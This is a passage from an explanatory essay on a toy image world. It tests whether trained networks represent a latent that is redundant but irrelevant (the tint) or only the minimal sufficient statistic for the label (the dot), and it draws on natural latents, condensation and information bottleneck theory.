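# What a network learns when one hidden variable is copied everywhere but useless and another is needed but appears once

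## The question, the toy world and the terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of hidden layers, each holding a list of numbers that changes with the input. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety examine these numbers to find out which facts about the input a trained network keeps. Under one account of abstraction, a learner comes to represent whatever many parts of its input share, while under a competing account it comes to represent only what its training task requires.

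A small artificial world can test the two accounts against each other. Take an image cut into square patches. One coin flip decides whether all the patches are tinted reddish or all are tinted bluish. A separate flip decides whether a small dot appears in the top left patch, the only place a dot can appear. Each patch also has its own random speckle. A network takes the whole image as input and must output whether the dot is there. The tint is in every patch but is irrelevant to this task. If the network has learned to answer correctly every time, do its hidden layers still record the tint?

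R is the tint, S is the dot and Y is the correct answer, with Y = S. Both accounts predict that the hidden layers will carry S, because a network could not answer correctly without it. They disagree only about R. The redundancy account predicts that the hidden layers will carry R as well, because every patch reveals it, while the sufficiency account predicts that they will drop R, because S alone determines the answer.

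### The terms

R and S are *latents*, hidden variables that help generate the data but that the network never receives directly. R is the copied latent and S is the needed one. The network receives the *observables* $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the parts the experimenter has divided the input into. Here they are the patches, and $X_1$ is the patch that may have a dot. Y is the target.

The *entropy* of a variable A measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

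$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so $H(R) = H(S) = 1$. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid B)$ is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. Any single patch reveals the tint, so $H(R \mid X_i) = 0$ for every $i$. The second patch leaves the dot as uncertain as before, so $H(S \mid X_2) = 1$.

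*Mutual information*, $I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$, is how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. R shares 1 bit with each patch and 0 bits with the target. S shares 1 bit with $X_1$, 0 bits with any other single patch, and 1 bit with the target.

The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, which, measured in bits, is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the network gave to the right answer. A network that gives probability 1/2 to each possible answer about the dot has a loss of 1 bit per image. A network that has learned S can bring the loss close to 0, and information about R does not help reduce it. Under another objective, such as predicting one patch from all the rest, R would reduce the loss by a full bit and S would not reduce it at all.

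A *representation* is the activations of a chosen layer, seen as a function of the input. To find out what a representation contains, experimenters freeze the network and train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a variable from the activations. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a very simple probe, a single linear layer that outputs a probability for each possible value. If errors are equally common on red and blue, a probe that predicts the tint correctly nine times in ten recovers 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of R, and one that is right half the time recovers none.

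Training a probe is useful because mutual information, which also measures what a representation contains, can be high even when the network has learned nothing. A network with random weights will usually map different images to different activations, and as long as it does, the activations still determine R and the mutual information is still 1 bit. But even a simple probe can find a good deal in an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen used one on the last convolutional layer of an untrained image classifier and could identify which letter an image contained more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. A high score after training therefore means little without the *untrained baseline*, the same measurement on the same network before training.

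### Where the question comes from

The redundancy account grew out of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, converge on similar concepts because there are only a limited number of good ways to summarize the world. In April 2021, after developing the idea for about a year, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth announced a project to test it. He hoped to build an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment, then check whether they matched the concepts that trained systems and people use.

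On this view, a summary is good because it turns up in many places. Wentworth's example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a rotating gear. Any small patch of the metal is enough to estimate the gear's speed, which predicts the motion of all the other patches. The tint of the toy image works the same way. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since formalised the idea in theorems in *Natural Latents*. Their standard example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle, which can be read from any little piece of its photograph.

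In *Natural Abstractions*, the best-known critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) split the hypothesis into two claims that people often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of information that a system encodes many times. The distinction matters in the toy world because, if every network trained on it kept S and dropped R, the networks would all have learned the same abstraction, but it would not be the redundant one.

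The toy world cannot test a weaker reading of the hypothesis. In the breakdown by Chan and colleagues, universality requires only that systems learn *subsets* of a common set of abstractions, so a network that ignored the tint would not be a counterexample. The redundancy account, as tested here, is the stronger claim that a trained system will learn the natural abstractions of its input whether or not its task requires them.

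Their main complaint about method was that almost two years after the announcement "there still haven't been major empirical tests", although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim. The critique's appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), quotes Wentworth's report of two small experiments that he never wrote up. He tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, which "basically did not work", and in a network that generates images, which went "quite well". Neither experiment bears on which of two competing variables a network keeps when it learns from a label.

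Later work was largely theoretical. According to the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth's periodic account of his research, he spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents and intended to check the theory by seeing how the mathematics applied to ordinary physical systems. In a later review of the critique, one of its three authors stood by the objections and had the impression that people now discussed natural abstractions much less.

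The sufficiency account is older and comes from statistics. The evidence on whether it holds for networks was already mixed in 2020, when Hermann and Lampinen summarised it. Some theoretical work suggested that deep networks discard information irrelevant to their task as they learn, but other researchers disputed how general this was. Several groups had also decoded features unrelated to the category from networks trained to recognise categories. It was unclear whether networks suppress irrelevant information or merely leave it unchanged.

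### Why ordinary data cannot settle it

We can't test the two accounts by looking inside a network trained on photographs, because the information that parts of a photograph share is very often the information the task needs.

In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) measured how redundantly photographs carry their labels. They filtered the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition, so that only one band of spatial frequencies remained, and trained a network on the result. In one high band, where a person can no longer recognise the picture, the network still classified 65% of the test images correctly. Every band they tried gave more than 60%. The frequency bands correspond to the toy world's patches, so the label of a photograph is something like a copied latent. The copying is far from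 perfect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a network restricted to the directions in which the images vary least reached only 20%, against 10% for guessing. Still, both accounts predict that a network trained on photographs of dogs will learn to represent "dog", so finding that representation favours neither.

The same problem weakens the evidence usually offered for convergence. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts humans recognise, and that researchers can graft parts of separately trained networks together. These observations are some evidence that learners end up with similar concepts, but very little evidence about why, since the learners share a world full of redundancy and a set of tasks that depend on it.

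In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) note that public models differ in data, architecture, size and objective all at once, so comparing them cannot identify what makes them agree. To get closer to the cause, they trained 101 models of their own under controlled conditions. They measured agreement as the share of an image's nearest neighbours, the images a model places closest to it, that two models have in common. On chest radiographs, two models trained on diagnostic labels and differing only in their random seed shared 6% to 10% of these neighbours. Pairs trained without diagnostic labels, by methods such as reconstructing hidden parts of the image, shared 41% to 80%.

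This is hard to reconcile with any view that the data alone determine what a network represents. It fits the sufficiency account fairly well, because if label training removes most of what distinguishes one radiograph from another, the choice of neighbours among images with the same diagnosis could be close to arbitrary. But other explanations also fit, such as that the label-trained models might hold the same variables and give them different weights when computing distances. Nobody has a list of the latents behind a chest radiograph, so we cannot tell from the neighbour counts which ones a model has lost.

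In a planted world, the experimenter knows the hidden variables, R and S, because they are built into the data. R's mutual information with the target is exactly zero, and the experimenter can vary the number of patches that carry R. Hermann and Lampinen chose synthetic images for much the same reason, since researchers cannot directly control how features relate to each other and to the labels in natural collections such as ImageNet.

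Planting also avoids an objection that Chan and colleagues raise against the theory, that what counts as redundant depends on how one divides the system into variables. Suppose two particles always sit on the same side of a line. Each particle's position then reveals the side, so the side is redundant. If we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy can vanish. Adding copies of a variable also changes what counts as redundant. In the toy world, the division into patches is part of the design, so it is clear whether R is redundant over the patches. A network may not use that division, however. An architecture that starts by processing patches separately has it built in, but one that mixes all the pixels in its first layer does not.

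### Whether anyone has run the test

No published experiment appears to have trained networks on exactly this world with both predictions written down beforehand. The closest related experiment uses one of Hermann and Lampinen's datasets, in which each image shows a large letter made up of many small copies of another letter. They trained networks to name one of the two letters and then probed for both. When the task is to name the large letter, the small one is effectively a copied latent, because it recurs across the image but doesn't help with the answer.

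After such training, the small letter was harder to decode than in the untrained network, but still decodable above chance. This result seems to lean towards the sufficiency account, although the strict form of that account predicts a complete loss of R.

The experiment matches the toy world only loosely, though. The large letter exists only in the arrangement of the small ones, so no single patch contains it, whereas one patch contains all of S. The experiment also did not study the effect of varying the number of copies. Large and small letters probably differ in how easily a network can extract them, which is a serious confound. In the same paper, when two features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. Hermann and Lampinen were also asking a different question, whether networks become sensitive to a feature by enhancing it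 or by suppressing its rivals, so they had no reason to state what a theory of redundancy would predict.

The appendix to the 2023 critique proposes a test that starts from images of handwritten digits. The experimenter would train a generative model on them, search for the smallest latent that makes the pixels independent of one another, and check whether that latent tracks the digit and the style of the handwriting. Success would show that the mathematics of redundancy picks out sensible abstractions in data, but not what a network represents after training on an unrelated label. The appendix also lists weaknesses of the test, including that the generative model may poorly approximate the true distribution of digits and that the information terms may be intractable to optimise. A planted world of a few coin flips avoids both problems, because the experimenter wrote the distribution and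 can compute each information term between latents, patches and target by counting cases.

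## What the redundancy account says and predicts

The redundancy account rests on a theorem about two properties a latent can have, mediation and redundancy. The theorem doesn't involve neural networks, so using it to predict anything about a trained network requires an extra assumption. That assumption is the most doubtful part of the account.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent of one another once we know its value:

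$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda)$$

The observables can then share information only through Λ. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die of unknown bias. A run of sixes suggests the die is loaded, which changes what we expect of the next roll. But if we already know the bias, the earlier rolls don't help us predict the next one.

Λ satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it, meaning there are functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with $\Lambda = f_i(X_i)$ for every $i$.

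Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so each comes with an error in bits. The redundancy error for observable $i$ is the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, between the true distribution and the product form above:

$$D_{KL}\Big(P[X,\Lambda]\ \Big\|\ P[\Lambda]\prod_i P[X_i\mid\Lambda]\Big)$$

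With two observables this equals $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information they still share when we know Λ.

In the toy world, with speckle that is independent from patch to patch, the errors are easy to work out by hand:

| Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Largest redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | $n-1$ | 0 |
| S, the dot | $n-1$ | 1 |
| R and S together | 0 | 1 |
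| R, the tint | 0 | 0 |

The $n-1$ appears because all $n$ patches carry the same tint bit, so treating them as independent counts it $n$ times instead of once. R is the only candidate in the table with no error of either kind, so it is an exact natural latent over the patches, while S fails both conditions.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem relates two latents, Λ and Λ′, which may differ. If Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

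Take two observables and suppose both conditions hold exactly. Redundancy gives $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Now fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are the same variable, so Λ′ must be independent of itself. For any value $v$ it could take, this means

$$P(\Lambda'=v \mid \lambda) = P(\Lambda'=v \mid \lambda)^2$$

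and the only probabilities equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. Λ′ therefore has just one possible value once we know λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version by manipulating diagrams of which variables depend on which. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* recasts the theorem in the language of entropy, where the two-observable case takes only a few lines. Start by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that $X_1$ would remove and the part it would leave:

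$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1)$$

The last term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$, because knowing Λ as well cannot increase the average uncertainty. To bound the other term, put $X_2$ alongside Λ′. This can only increase the information shared with $X_1$, and the total splits in two:

$$I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2;X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid X_2,\Lambda)$$

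The final term here is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$, since nothing can share more information about Λ′ than there is uncertainty about it. Adding up gives

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

So the uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, or $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ if neither redundancy error exceeds $\epsilon_{red}$.

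Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of fair, for which the two medians can easily differ.

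The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Entering the two redundancy errors separately, as 0 and 0.058, halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is only slightly loose here.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent Λ is both a mediator and redundant. Because Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, since a mediator determines every redundant variable. Any two natural latents therefore determine each other, so they are the same variable up to a relabelling of values. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) had already derived approximate versions of all three results.

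In the toy world, the whole image is a mediator. Patch 5 alone is also a mediator, because it reveals the tint, which is all the patches share. Both mediators determine R. Any quantity that we can read from every patch separately must be a function of the tint.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the theorem to answer a question about translation. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables but explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. A natural latent provides this guarantee, by the argument just given. No other latent does, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be a function of each, which makes it redundant by definition.

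An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables satisfy a deterministic constraint, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and are independent given the shared value. For the patches, the constraint is that their tints match. A little noise can break this condition. If $X_1$ is a fair coin and $X_2$ copies it correctly nine times in ten, all four combinations of values occur, so no function of one coin always equals a function of the other unless both functions are constant. The coins still share 0.53 bits of information, so they are not independent given a constant, and no exact natural latent exists.

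Information theorists studied the two halves of this problem separately in the 1970s. The common information of Gács and Körner is the entropy of the largest variable that each of two observables determines alone. Wyner's common information is the least information about the pair that a mediator can carry. They sit on either side of the mutual information:

$$C_{GK} \le I(X_1;X_2) \le C_{Wyner}$$

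A redundant variable contains at most as much information as the observables share, and a mediator contains at least that much. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the largest redundant variable and the smallest mediator both contain exactly the shared amount. For two patches of the toy image, all three quantities are 1 bit. For the noisy coins, the largest redundant variable contains 0 bits, the coins share 0.53 bits, and the smallest mediator contains 0.87 bits, so no exact natural latent exists.

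### Each observable alone, or all but any one

A single roll gives little information about a die's bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate. The bias is therefore weakly redundant, though not redundant in the strong sense used so far. The exact theorem still holds with weak redundancy, because the observables are independent given the mediator, and a variable that we can compute whichever one of them we leave out cannot then depend on any of them. Wentworth and Lorell's approximate bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, so they recommend grouping observables. Treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables makes the bias strongly redundant, at least approximately, and should give much better bounds.

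This difference matters for the design of the toy world. S currently fails even weak redundancy, because removing the top left patch removes all trace of the dot. If the dot were drawn in two patches, we could discard any single patch and still find it. S would then be weakly redundant, and R and S together would form a weak natural latent, so the weak version of the redundancy account would predict that a network represents both. If the image had more than two patches, there would be no exact natural latent in the strong sense, since R alone would not explain everything the patches share. The needed latent therefore has to appear in exactly one patch for the two accounts to disagree clearly.

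### Latents that the observables do not fix

So far each observable, or each group of them, has fixed the latent. Many useful latents are not like this. No finite number of flips fixes the exact bias of a coin. A *stochastic* natural latent satisfies mediation and a looser form of redundancy, in which one observable may leave us uncertain about the latent but the other adds nothing further:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) = 0$$

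A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, gave an everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, then once you've looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, although you still don't know exactly what it is. The *deterministic* natural latent here is whether the temperature is above the switching point.

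If the conditions hold exactly, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The possible observations fall into blocks. The observables are independent within each block, and either one reveals which block it is. Adding random noise to the block label gives a stochastic natural latent, and removing the noise recovers a deterministic one.

The approximate case has been much harder. The 2025 post claimed to prove that the deterministic errors were at most nine times the stochastic ones, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step, in which the proof replaced the latent with a fresh sample drawn from one observable. The theorems above did not depend on that proof, but the flaw removed Wentworth and Lorell's stated assurance that they could write about deterministic latents alone without losing generality.

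*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) then gave partial results by bounding the errors of simple candidates that are always available, such as a constant or a copy of one observable. In August, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gave a complete proof, produced with the help of language models and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two finite observables there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent.

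In the discussion below the post, contributors reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, showed that it cannot be lower than 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observables. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2.

The claim is now proved, but the factor of 96 is still too large for much practical use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.05 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 4.8 bits, which doesn't help when the latent is a single coin flip carrying at most 1 bit. The theorem also bounds only the sum of the errors. One comment describes a pair of noisy coins where requiring a mediation error as small as the stochastic latent's can increase the redundancy error by an unlimited factor. These limits don't affect R, which is exact and deterministic, but they would matter in a noisier version of the toy world and in applying the theory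 to natural data.

### From the theorem to a trained network

The theorems are about agents that assign probabilities to all the observables and use latents to explain how those observables depend on each other. A network trained to detect the dot isn't such an agent, because its loss doesn't depend on how often reddish patches sit next to each other.

A hidden layer that holds only S does not mediate, because the second and third patches still share their tint when we know S. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and R can be absent without contradicting it. The activations of an untrained network usually do mediate, but so does the raw image. We can't tell from the theorem what training will do in either case.

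Wentworth and Lorell offer two suggestions, but no proof, for why different minds converge on the same concepts. This was not their main question.

One argument is that systems that must predict some observables from others, and have limited capacity somewhere along the way, "will often tend to represent natural latents as intermediates". This is plausible. If a network has to predict the right half of the toy image from the left half through a one-bit channel, the best use of the channel is to send the tint (R). But the argument depends on the system having to predict observables. If we put the same one-bit channel in the middle of the dot detector, the bit has to carry S, which leaves no room for R.

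The other suggestion is that systems whose reasoning must not depend on any single input will tend to track natural latents. Suppose the experimenter hides patches at random during training. A network trained to report the tint can get it from whichever patches remain, so pooling them is useful. A network trained to find the dot gains nothing from the tint, even when the top left patch is hidden.

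So neither suggestion gives a reason to expect R in a network trained on the label. To predict R, the redundancy account must also assume that trained networks come to represent the natural latents of their input even when their objective does not reward it. We can call this the *carry-over assumption*. One possible reason to believe it is that the tint affects every patch, so it accounts for a lot of the variation that reaches the early layers. But such reasons concern how networks learn, and the mathematics would still hold if a network violated the assumption.

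With the assumption in place, the account predicts that a probe can decode R after the network is trained on the dot, and more easily than from the untrained network. Its prediction is less clear when the number of copies changes. R is an exact natural latent whether the image has two tinted patches or sixty-four, and the definitions do not make it more natural with sixty-four. Strong redundancy over the whole set of patches fails as soon as one patch has no tint, while weak redundancy holds as long as at least two patches are tinted. These conditions only give thresholds, so predicting that R becomes steadily easier to decode with each extra copy requires another premise about learning.

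The network needs S, although S is not a natural latent over the patches. The redundancy account can therefore only explain some of what networks represent, and something else must explain why the network represents S.

### Condensation, which has a place for both latents

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* sets out a related theory that sorts latents by which observables they contribute to. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it as a problem of organising notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor arrives with several questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched as small as possible for every combination of questions, however much text is stored.

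In the formal version, the questions are observables, the notebooks are latents, and the score is entropy. The latents tagged with an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. A latent's score counts only the information it adds to the latents with broader tags that the clerk fetches with it. The total score for a query can't be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in the query. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains that this joint entropy is also a lower limit on the average length of a code for those observables. If the total score equals the joint entropy for every possible query, the condensation is perfect.

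Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives an example close to the toy world. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words then takes one of two values from that topic. Filing the words separately takes 2 bits each, so a query about two words takes 4 bits, although their joint entropy is only 3 because they share the topic. Filing the topic once, under all three words, brings every query down to its entropy, but filing it under only two of them does not.

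The same calculation works for the patches. If the speckle in each patch has an entropy of $h$ bits, we can file the tint under all the patches, each speckle under its own patch, and the dot under patch 1, at the top left. A query about patches 2 and 3 then takes $1 + 2h$ bits, which is exactly their joint entropy. A query about patches 1 and 2 takes $2 + 2h$ bits, which is also exact, because it includes the dot. If we filed the dot under every patch, the query about patches 2 and 3 would take one bit too many. So the theory places R at the top, among the latents that contribute to every observable, and S at the bottom, among those that contribute to only one. Demski believes that natural latents leave out this bottom layer.

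Condensation has a place for S but doesn't single it out. It combines all the latents with the same tags, so the dot and the speckle of the top left patch end up as one latent. Demski describes the bottom layer as roughly the noise that remains after removing everything the observables have in common. Only the label distinguishes the dot from that noise, and the label is not one of the patches. If we added it to the observables, S would get tags of its own. So condensation doesn't explain why a network would keep the dot and ignore the speckle.

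Eisenstat's main theorem is that if two systems of latents both condense the same observables well, then for each set of observables they hold roughly the same information at that level and above. Like the result in the natural latents paper, it concerns good descriptions of the data, not training. Not all data have a good condensation. The follow-up, *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), studies a looser version in which recovering a latent may take many observables. In one example, each observation records the sum of rolls from a few biased dice, so no single observation reveals any die's bias. Eisenstat suspects that even this version excludes many natural cases, including the colours at different points of a visual scene. The toy image condenses perfectly only because it is built from independent coin flips.

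Kirchner did look inside a network, a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on the three-word sequences. A linear probe recovered the topic with perfect accuracy, and measuring which words the topic was correlated with correctly identified all three words as its tags. The redundancy account would predict this, but knowing the topic also helps a language model predict the next word, because it halves the number of words to choose between. Since the shared bit was useful, we can't tell from this experiment whether a network would have kept it otherwise.

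## What the minimal sufficient statistic account says and predicts

The sufficiency account starts from the target, while the redundancy account defines a natural latent from the input alone. The mathematics of sufficiency is older and simpler, but both accounts need an added assumption about how networks learn before they imply anything about trained networks.

### Sufficiency, in statistics and in prediction

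The statistician Ronald Fisher defined sufficiency in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). He described the aim of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which means replacing a mass of observations with a few numbers that keep all the information relevant to the question and leave out the rest. A *statistic* is any quantity we can calculate from a sample. It is *sufficient* for an unknown parameter if, once we know it, no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter.

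Suppose we want to estimate the bias of Carol's coin from 1,000 flips. The number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias. The median is not sufficient, since 501 heads and 990 heads give the same median but suggest very different biases. The complete list of flips is also sufficient, so a sufficient statistic need not be short. Fisher also noticed that what counts as relevant depends on the question. For the same sample, different information is relevant if we want only the spread of a population and not its mean.

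For a network, the target Y takes the place of the parameter. A representation T, computed from the input X, is sufficient for Y if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid T)$$

or equivalently if $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$. Someone who sees only T can then predict Y as well as someone who sees the whole input. In the toy world S is sufficient, and so are R and S together and the whole image. R alone is not.

Low cross-entropy forces a representation to be nearly sufficient. No prediction computed from T can have an average loss below $H(Y \mid T)$, which means that

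$$I(T;Y) \ge H(Y) - \text{loss}$$

A dot detector with a loss of 0.05 bits must therefore hold at least 0.95 bits about the dot in every layer that no connection bypasses. The inequality does not limit how much other information those layers hold.

### The smallest sufficient representation

A sufficient representation is *minimal* if we can compute it from every other sufficient representation. Equivalently, any further processing that we cannot reverse would lose information about Y (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019, *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*).

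We can construct it directly. Put two inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the same group exactly when $P(Y=y \mid x) = P(Y=y \mid x')$ for every $y$, and let the representation record only the group. This is sufficient, because all the inputs in a group share one distribution of Y. To see that it is minimal, take any other sufficient representation T and suppose that $T(x) = T(x')$. Then

$$P(Y \mid x) = P(Y \mid T(x)) = P(Y \mid T(x')) = P(Y \mid x')$$

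so $x$ and $x'$ are in the same group. T never merges inputs from different groups, which means that we can read the group from T.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, note that this grouping has the lowest entropy of any that keeps all the predictive information. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had already proposed the same construction in work on scientific explanation, but apparently no one had connected it to sufficient statistics.

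The toy world has two groups of images, those with a dot and those without. Each group contains reddish and bluish images with every pattern of speckle, so knowing an image's group reveals only whether it has a dot. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore S.

### The answer depends on the loss

Grouping inputs by $P(Y \mid x)$ is right for cross-entropy but finer than some other losses require. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, therefore defines sufficiency relative to a loss. A representation is sufficient if a network could use it to compute, for each input, an output with the lowest expected loss. When each input has a unique best output, the smallest sufficient representation groups inputs with the same best output. Sevetlidis calls this grouping the *Bayes quotient*.

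| Loss | Best output, and so the Bayes quotient |
|---|---|
| Zero-one loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) | The most probable class |
| Squared loss | The mean of Y given the input |
| Log loss (cross-entropy) | The full distribution of Y given the input |

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another. Under zero-one loss, the best answer to both is "yes", so a representation can merge them. Under log loss, it has to keep them apart because the network should report different probabilities.

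The choice of loss makes no difference in the basic toy world, where the dot determines the label. Label noise can change that. Suppose the experimenter flips the label on 10% of reddish images and 30% of bluish ones. The more likely label still matches the dot, so the quotient under zero-one loss is still S. Under log loss, however, a network that sees a dot should now give the dot label a probability of 0.9 on a reddish image and 0.7 on a bluish one, so it needs R as well. This is true even though R on its own still shares 0 bits with the target. So $I(R;Y) = 0$ isn't enough to make the copied latent useless. It must also add no information about the label once we know S, that is, $I(R;Y \mid S) = 0$.

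Sevetlidis works through a small example in which one representation holds too little information and another holds too much. Let D be a fair coin, L a number from 1 to 5 and U an irrelevant number with seven possible values, all independent. When D is heads, the probability that the label is "yes" is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on L. When D is tails, it is one minus that value. D determines which label is more likely, and L determines how much more likely. The losses below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

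| Representation | Possible values | Log loss, exact | Log loss after learning from 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0.5623 | 0.5624 |
| D and L | 10 | 0.5038 | 0.5043 |
| D, L and U | 70 | 0.5038 | 0.5073 |

Leaving out L raises the exact loss by about 0.059 nats, which is the information about the label that L adds to D. Including U doesn't change the loss, so the minimal representation has the same exact loss as one that also carries an irrelevant variable.

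The last column shows a small penalty for using U, because a predictor that sees U has to estimate 70 probabilities from the examples instead of 10. A standard approximation for the excess loss is the number of estimated probabilities divided by twice the number of examples. This gives 0.0035 nats with U and 0.0005 without it, which matches the table. But the penalty applies to new data. On the training data, a predictor that also sees U can fit at least as well as one that doesn't, so minimising the training loss provides no reason to discard U.

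### An objective that does reward minimality

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed an objective with an explicit charge for irrelevant information. We choose a representation T, which may involve some randomness, to minimise

$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term is a penalty of one unit for each bit that T keeps about the input, and the second is a reward of β for each bit it keeps about the target. In one of the paper's examples, the input is speech and the target is the words spoken. A transcript contains far less information than the sound wave, but it keeps all the information relevant to that target.

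The objective is easy to calculate for the toy world. With $n$ patches and $h$ bits of speckle in each:

| Representation | $I(T;X)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 1 | $1-\beta$ |
| R and S | 2 | 1 | $2-\beta$ |
| Whole image | $2+nh$ | 1 | $2+nh-\beta$ |

The objective is lowest for S when β is above 1. When β is below 1, keeping information raises the objective, so the constant is the best choice. Including R adds one unit to the objective whatever the value of β.

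Considering representations outside the table doesn't rescue R. Tishby and colleagues show that the optimal T satisfies

$$p(t \mid x) \propto p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{KL}[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)\,]\big)$$

The input appears on the right-hand side only through $p(y \mid x)$. Two images that differ only in tint have the same $p(y \mid x)$, so the optimal code treats them identically and cannot encode R.

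Cvitkovic and Koliander explain that, for discrete variables, minimising $I(T;X)$ among the representations that keep the most information about Y gives exactly the minimal sufficient statistics. Ordinary training uses only the cross-entropy, which has no $I(T;X)$ term, so the last three rows of the table tie.

### Does ordinary training compress anyway?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, seemed to provide evidence that gradient descent supplies the missing term on its own. They trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer about 12 binary inputs. They then divided each unit's activation range into 30 equal bins and used the binned values to calculate how much information each layer held about the input and the label.

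Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. For the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input. They attributed this loss to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. Once the error is small, they argued, this noise makes the weights drift randomly, which removes information that isn't needed to predict the label. The trained layers ended up very close to the theoretical optimum for the bottleneck objective, although they hadn't been trained on it. If this held generally, a trained network would come close to the minimal sufficient statistic without any special objective, much as the sufficiency account predicts.

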